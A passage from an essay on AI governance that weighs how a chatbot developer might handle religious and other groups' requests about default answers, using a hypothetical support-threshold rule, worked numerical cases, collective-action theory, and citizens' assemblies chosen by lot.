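The safest arrangement is for each user to turn on a religious setting herself and be able to turn it off without anyone finding out. She may choose to have the chatbot hold her to her community's rules, as Thomas chose to be stricter than his friend. A parent's control over a young child's account is a harder case, but even there the chatbot should tell a child who describes abuse how to get help.

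### Needs, rights and bids for influence

Thomas asked for unemployment benefits. He did not ask the foundry to stop making tank turrets. This difference helps to sort the claims that groups make on an AI system:

| Request | What kind of claim it is | What should decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A voice assistant that waits for a person with a stammer | A need | Whether it works, and the cost |
| A user's own rules on food or prayer | A right of conscience | Her word, unless others would suffer |
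| Correction of a false statement about a sect | A right to accuracy | Evidence |
| Removal of a restricted ceremonial song | A right based on history | The people's connection to the song |
| Better service in a small language | A need with a shared cost | Need first, then a share or a number |
| A mention of prayer for everyone who is grieving | A bid for influence over a default | How many people want it, and how many object |
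| Answers that discourage members from leaving | A bid for control over dissenters | No amount of support is enough |

Groups have a reason to describe every request as a need or a right, because doing so would exempt them from the threshold. A church might say, perhaps correctly, that secular answers about grief hurt its members. The developer can test the claim by offering members a setting that makes the chatbot mention prayer. If that meets the need, the church still needs wide support to change anyone else's answers. If the church replies that people outside it must hear about prayer too, it is asking for influence over them.

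Settings cannot meet every need, because some needs depend on what the chatbot says to other people. A Jehovah's Witness who loses a job offer because a chatbot gave the employer false information about her faith cannot protect herself by changing her own settings. The correction has to reach everyone, but it should not require a threshold, since no user has a legitimate interest in a false answer. The number of supporters matters when people disagree about what the chatbot should value and have to share one default.

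## A worked threshold rule for an AI system

A developer that separates needs and rights from bids for influence still has to decide how many supporters a bid for influence requires. The rule below is a hypothetical one for testing that question. It applies to the chatbot from the earlier examples, which has 600 million monthly users, and covers only the chatbot's defaults, not its hard safety rules. Excluding those rules is close to current practice, since OpenAI said of its 2025 survey that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the chain of command.

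### The rule

To get a hearing, a group needs 10,000 genuine supporters, with at least a tenth of them in each of three countries. The developer assumes that 20% of registrations are sybils, so the group must submit 12,500 registrations. If the request concerns only one country's default, all the supporters can come from that country. A group that qualifies gets a meeting and a written answer within 90 days.

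A group has weight if it makes up at least 1% of the affected population, meaning the monthly users who would get different answers if the request were granted. The developer measures this share with a random survey. Once a group has weight, the developer tallies its responses separately whenever it surveys users about that default. The developer shortlists the most widely accepted wording and any others within three percentage points of it, then adopts the one the group accepts most. If several groups have weight, it adopts the shortlisted wording whose lowest acceptance rate among those groups is highest.

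Suppose 72% of all users accept a secular answer about grief, and 69% accept one that offers a religious perspective. Within the group, 30% accept the first answer and 80% accept the second. The developer adopts the second, but would have chosen the first if it had looked only at the overall figures.

Whether the developer accommodates a group depends on how the change would affect everyone else. If a setting would give members what they want, the group needs only to have qualified for a hearing, and the developer adds the setting without changing the default. If members need a new default, the group must have qualified for weight, and the share of non-members who find the answer acceptable must not fall by more than five points. A change that causes a larger drop needs majority support in a random sample of affected users.

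| Part | Provision |
|---|---|
| Denominator | Monthly users whose answers would change, counted on the day of the application |
| Renewal | Weight lasts two years, and a group keeps it unless its share has fallen below 0.75% |
| Appeal | An outside panel can order a recount or a new answer, but cannot choose the default |
| Published reasons | The request, the count, the method of checking, the decision, and what evidence would change it |
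| Claims of need or right | One person can apply, and evidence decides the claim, whatever the number of supporters |

The developer also has to say whether it counts weekly or monthly users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion monthly users in June, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). One per cent is 9 million people on the weekly figure and over 10 million on the monthly one. The rule therefore fixes the period in advance, so that the developer cannot pick the higher figure after seeing who has applied.

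### Four invented claimants

| Claimant | Users or genuine supporters | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion with 16 million followers | 1.2 million users | Mention faith to the bereaved | Hearing, and weight in one country |
| Sect with 4,000 members | 4,000 at most | Stop using an insulting nickname | Nothing |
| Campaign with 60,000 registrations, 90% of them fake | 6,000 supporters | Recommend a counselling app | Hearing, by mistake |
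| Deaf users with no organisation | 3 million users | Captions for spoken answers, but nobody applies | Nothing |

The religion has 0.2% of the world's 8 billion people. If its followers use the chatbot at the average rate, 1.2 million of them are users, and about one in 96 has to register. A notice at weekly worship might be enough to get that many to do so. The religion's share of users worldwide is a fifth of what it needs to gain weight at that level. But if 400,000 of its followers are among the 20 million users in one country, its 2% share there gives it weight over that country's default.

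The developer can offer followers a setting straight away. Suppose the religion persuades the appeal panel that this is not enough, because newly bereaved people rarely think of changing their settings. A survey in the country finds that 80% of non-members accept the present answer, 77% would accept one that asks whether the user wants a religious perspective, and 62% would accept one that recommends prayer. Adding the question lowers acceptance by three points, which is within the five-point limit, so the developer makes that change. Recommending prayer would lower it by 18 points, so that change would need a majority of affected users.

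The result depends too much on where followers live. If the same 1.2 million users were spread evenly across the world, the religion would make up 0.2% of users in each country and have no weight in any of them, while a religion a third of its size could have weight in a single country. Requiring either 1% of users or one million users would correct this, but up to 600 separate groups could then qualify worldwide instead of 100. If each group's tally takes 400 interviews at $10 each, the maximum cost of a survey rises from $400,000 to $2.4 million. With so many groups, any given wording would probably be disliked by at least one, so the separate tallies would be of little help in choosing between wordings.

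The sect cannot reach 10,000 supporters even if every member registers. If the chatbot made a false statement about the sect's practices, one member could have it corrected by supplying evidence. But the nickname is in common use, so the chatbot has made no factual error, and nobody needs the change to use the product. The request therefore counts as a bid for influence and fails, although granting it would hardly inconvenience other users.

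Lowering the threshold to 1,000 genuine supporters, and therefore 1,250 registrations, would let the sect qualify if just under a third of its members registered. If that raised the number of petitions from 50 a year to 500, and each took a week of staff time, the developer would need about ten more employees. A cheaper fix is a separate test for requests about how the chatbot describes a group. Such a request could qualify with the support of half the group's members, as long as they number at least 100. However, someone would have to count the members, and leaders could lower the total by leaving out their critics.

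The fake campaign gets its hearing because the developer deducts the standard 20% from its 60,000 registrations and counts 48,000 supporters, when 54,000 of the registrations are fake. Those fakes would have cost about $14,000 at the American price for phone verification. The developer should inspect a sample from the campaign's own list, as the membership formula requires. A sample of 20 entries would be enough here, because about 18 would be fake, whereas a list with the expected 20% would produce ten or more fakes in only about one such sample in 400.

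Inspection works only if the inspectors can recognise fakes. They would have to identify about 93% of the fakes in the sample to bring their estimate of genuine supporters below 10,000. If they identified only half, they would estimate 33,000 and let the campaign through. The developer could add a rule that organisers must clean up any list on which inspectors find more than 30% fakes. However, opponents could then delay an honest petition with 10,000 signatures by spending about $1,300 to add 5,000 fakes. The developer should therefore show organisers the suspect entries and let them resubmit without starting again.

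If the developer grants a hearing by mistake, it holds a meeting and writes a letter unnecessarily. The campaign could not then win weight in the same way, because if a survey invited 2,000 users at random from 600 million accounts, there would be a more than four in five chance that none of the campaign's 54,000 accounts received an invitation.

Deaf users have the strongest claim of the four groups, but the rule gives them no standing. To gain it, only one in 240 of them would have to register, or a single user could apply on grounds of need, but nobody has done either. The example is artificial because many countries have associations of deaf people, but other groups with a shared difficulty have no organisation.

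To fix this, the rule should require the developer to look for such groups. A random survey of 20,000 users would include about 100 deaf people and cost $200,000 at $10 an interview. It should not be conducted by telephone, which would exclude many deaf people. Testing the feature with deaf people before release would cost less and find the fault sooner. The developer could also pay an independent advocate to apply on behalf of people with no organisation. An advocate might ask for captions when many deaf users would prefer sign language, so the developer should check the request with a sample of those users.

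### Whether any cutoff is arbitrary

Under this rule, a group with 10,000 supporters gets a hearing and a group with 9,999 does not, though one more supporter doesn't justify the difference. Deciding case by case would still mean hearing some groups and refusing others, and outsiders would find it harder to see where the line was.

A developer can also test whether the threshold is sensible by recording how many petitions reveal a fault it did not know about. If petitions with 10,000 to 12,000 supporters are as useful as those with 100,000, the threshold is probably too high. If most of these smaller petitions repeat complaints that the developer has already answered, lowering the threshold would achieve little. Ten thousand is a reasonable first guess because it is only one user in 60,000, and because lowering the threshold later would be easier than raising it, which would take away a hearing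 from groups that have come to expect one.

### Whether thresholds reward organisation

The deaf users' case illustrates an argument from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose captions would be worth $50 a year to each of the 3 million deaf users, or $150 million a year in total, and campaigning for them would take $20,000 worth of one person's time. The campaigner would gain $50 a year and would get the same captions if somebody else ran the campaign, so each user has a reason to wait. Olson concluded that members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on it, unless someone compels them or offers each contributor a separate reward.

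Organisations that already exist for another purpose can avoid this problem. Olson's examples include American veterans' associations, which attract members with clubs, companionship and insurance, and lobby the government as a by-product. A church can use its weekly services and mailing lists in a similar way, although Olson thought his theory explained little about religious lobbies because their members' motives are too complex. He used the term "forgotten groups" for those that lose out, such as migrant farm workers, who have urgent common interests but no lobby.

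Olson's argument applies less to seeking a hearing than to other kinds of collective action. He observed that signing a petition takes so little effort that many people do not notice it. A large group's difficulty is finding someone to start the petition, and its size can help with that. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell showed that Olson's conclusion about size holds only when the cost of a benefit rises with the number of people who share it. Lobbying for a new rule costs about the same however many people the rule would help.

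In their model, each person has a probability p of being willing and able to pay the whole cost. The chance that a group of n people contains at least one such person is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% in a group of ten, 63% in a group of 100 and almost 100% in a group of 1,000. If one person in 100,000 would run a petition about a chatbot, the 3 million deaf users would include about 30 such people, while the sect would have a 4% chance of including at least one.

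Those 30 people still have to reach the others. Oliver and Marwell found that large groups benefit more from their size when members have social ties, and the deaf users in this example have few. AI may make organising easier. David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes advocacy groups that use it to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures, though the same tools could help the organisers of a fake campaign. Olson's objection is therefore a good reason to keep the threshold for a hearing low, and a stronger reason to require the developer to look for problems that nobody has reported.

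### Whether user settings make group claims unnecessary

Most of what the religion wants for its own followers does not require collective standing. A follower can tell the chatbot about her faith without changing anyone else's answers. OpenAI similarly says it is investing in personalisation because no single set of behaviours will suit everyone.

Competition could strengthen the case for settings, since users neglected by one company can move to another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models a market of several AI providers with different aims. It assumes, among other things, that each provider's interests are roughly a weighted sum of users' interests, with no negative weights, and that at least one provider gives each user's interests positive weight. The second assumption is plausible for a religion with 1.2 million users, but a sect of 4,000 may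 be too small for any provider to consider, in which case competition would not help it.

Settings also help only the people who use them. In August 2025, Sam Altman reported that the share of ChatGPT users who used reasoning models each day rose after OpenAI stopped relying on people to pick a model by hand, from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had used the old menu to upgrade. Some who didn't upgrade may have preferred the faster model, so the figures are an imperfect guide to settings about values. But if 7% of the religion's users turned on a faith setting, 84,000 would have it and more than 1.1 million would still get the default.

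Menus may also lack the choice a group wants. The controls OpenAI added in December 2025 adjusted ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, and number of headers and emojis, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is*. Users could already write custom instructions about anything, including religion, but they had to know what to ask for.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a method that adjusts a model to a description of the user's values. It improved the answers for people with every kind of value priority, but the model still matched some priorities less closely than others. If the followers of one religion were among the people it served badly, they would have a collective complaint about the setting itself. The method also requires information about what each person values, and according to the paper, the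 same technique could help someone persuade that person. Using it responsibly therefore requires informed consent that the user can withdraw.

What the chatbot tells other people can also cause problems. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that a system can satisfy each user while increasing polarisation and weakening shared knowledge. If every user could choose how the chatbot describes the sect, hostile neighbours might choose the insulting nickname and the worst rumours. Those answers would satisfy the neighbours but harm the sect.

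A developer could also offer several defaults, which OpenAI mentions as possible future work. If it offered ten, each reflecting a different outlook, it would have to decide which outlooks deserved one, and groups would compete for those places. Settings should therefore come first, because they meet many requests with little effect on anyone else. But they cannot replace group claims about shared defaults, missing features or descriptions of the group.

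### Who should set the numbers

A developer that writes its own threshold can also decide when to enforce it. When Facebook's 2009 vote favored the company, Facebook said it would ignore its 30% turnout rule and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It did apply the rule to both 2012 votes, which went against the company.

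Accurate counting did not solve the problem. Facebook had an independent auditor examine the tabulation of the June 2012 vote, but the auditor had no say over the 30% rule. Facebook also defined the "active users" from whom the 30% was calculated. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) notes that critics objected to this definition, which did not require a person to visit the site. Schaeffer went further and wrote that Facebook had "designed this outcome".

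AI companies have similar control over their rules. Askell and Carlsmith led the writing of Claude's constitution, which also credits three other people, several Claude models and "many other contributors". Landemore says a small team inside Anthropic wrote it with advice from a few outside experts, without asking the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

The same conflict of interest affects safety testing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators continuing access to their systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Audrey Tang, 2026) replies that evaluators engaged by the companies cannot reassure a rival if they judge against risk limits the companies define. An appeal panel under the rule above would have the same weakness if the developer could change the thresholds whenever it lost.

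The developer should therefore publish the thresholds before it accepts any petition, and change them only with the panel's consent. If it waives a threshold for one group, it should have to apply the lower number to every group for the next two years. Under this rule, Facebook could not have waived its threshold in 2009 without lowering the threshold for later votes.

These limits don't settle who appoints the panel. Members whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to rule against it. A government could appoint them instead, but it might favour groups that share its politics. If groups that already have standing made the appointments, they could keep newcomers out. Choosing members by lot avoids giving this power to the developer, the government or existing groups.

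### An assembly chosen by lot

Landemore's plan would give the public a direct part in writing a global constitution for AI, which goes much further than choosing a panel. It has three stages. First, AI companies would use their models to question very large numbers of people online and produce a draft within months, showing where regions disagreed. Next, participants would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third stage would begin with local and national citizens' assemblies, which are groups of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Referendums would be held where possible, and a final global assembly could approve, amend or replace the earlier versions.

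Some evidence suggests that consultation on this scale is practical. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. Meta held small-group discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. Anthropic's project consisted of interviews and Meta's discussions concerned harassment in virtual reality, so neither shows that so many people could agree on the rules for an AI system.

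Landemore concedes that a draft based on the companies' users would have limited legitimacy, and that the models are not neutral. The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. A model with that bias could weaken the religion's views while summarising them. The companies would also run the first stage, so they would still be judging their own case until an independent assembly took over.

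A different version would use selection by lot within a company. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and John Tasioulas to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world.

Selection by lot removes several faults of the threshold rule. Suppose a developer drew an assembly of 1,000 people at random from its 600 million users. On average, it would include five deaf users, although they have no organisation, and two members of the religion, which would not have to collect signatures. Together, the 54,000 fake accounts would have less than a one-in-ten chance of receiving any invitation. No group would need to reach a cutoff, and if an independent body ran the draw, the developer could not choose which groups to hear.

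The sect gains almost nothing, because even if all 4,000 members used the chatbot, they would have about a 1 in 150 chance of getting a single seat. Larger groups would have a similar problem in a smaller assembly. An assembly of 150, which is easier to bring together in person, would have no deaf member 47% of the time. Organisers can reserve seats for certain groups, but they must then decide which groups deserve one and how large a group must be, so they still need a threshold.

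Choosing members by lot also does not settle who may speak for a group. A randomly chosen follower of the religion can say what she thinks, and her leaders cannot silence her by claiming to represent everyone. But other followers have not authorised her to accept a compromise. Her role also ends with the assembly, so no member would be responsible for checking whether the next model kept the promised default.

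*AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes government by lot more broadly, arguing that people take part in politics mainly as members of lasting groups, such as parties, churches and movements, which shape what they want and teach them to bargain. A group that loses one dispute accepts the result partly because it expects to negotiate again, but an assembly that meets once offers no later negotiation.

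The paper discusses the formula used to allocate donated kidneys to American patients. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to share it with patients and donors' families. These groups disagreed about fairness for a decade before reaching a compromise most of them could accept. A developer that releases new models every few months cannot take ten years to settle each default, but it can keep meeting the same groups and record what it has promised them. The paper accepts that assemblies can supplement such negotiations, and its criticism applies mainly to using assemblies alone.

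An assembly would be most useful for decisions the developer should not make by itself. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at stating a society's values in advance and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults quickly. An assembly could therefore set the numbers in the threshold rule, decide how much of a burden non-members should bear, and review the requests the developer refused each year. Staff would still handle individual petitions.

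The assembly would also have to decide which groups could address it, and a sect with no member in the assembly would depend entirely on that decision. The assembly could use a support threshold to decide who may give evidence, as long as the threshold included the lower test for requests about how the chatbot describes a group. With 2,000 supporters, the sect could then put its case about the nickname to people who had probably never heard of it.
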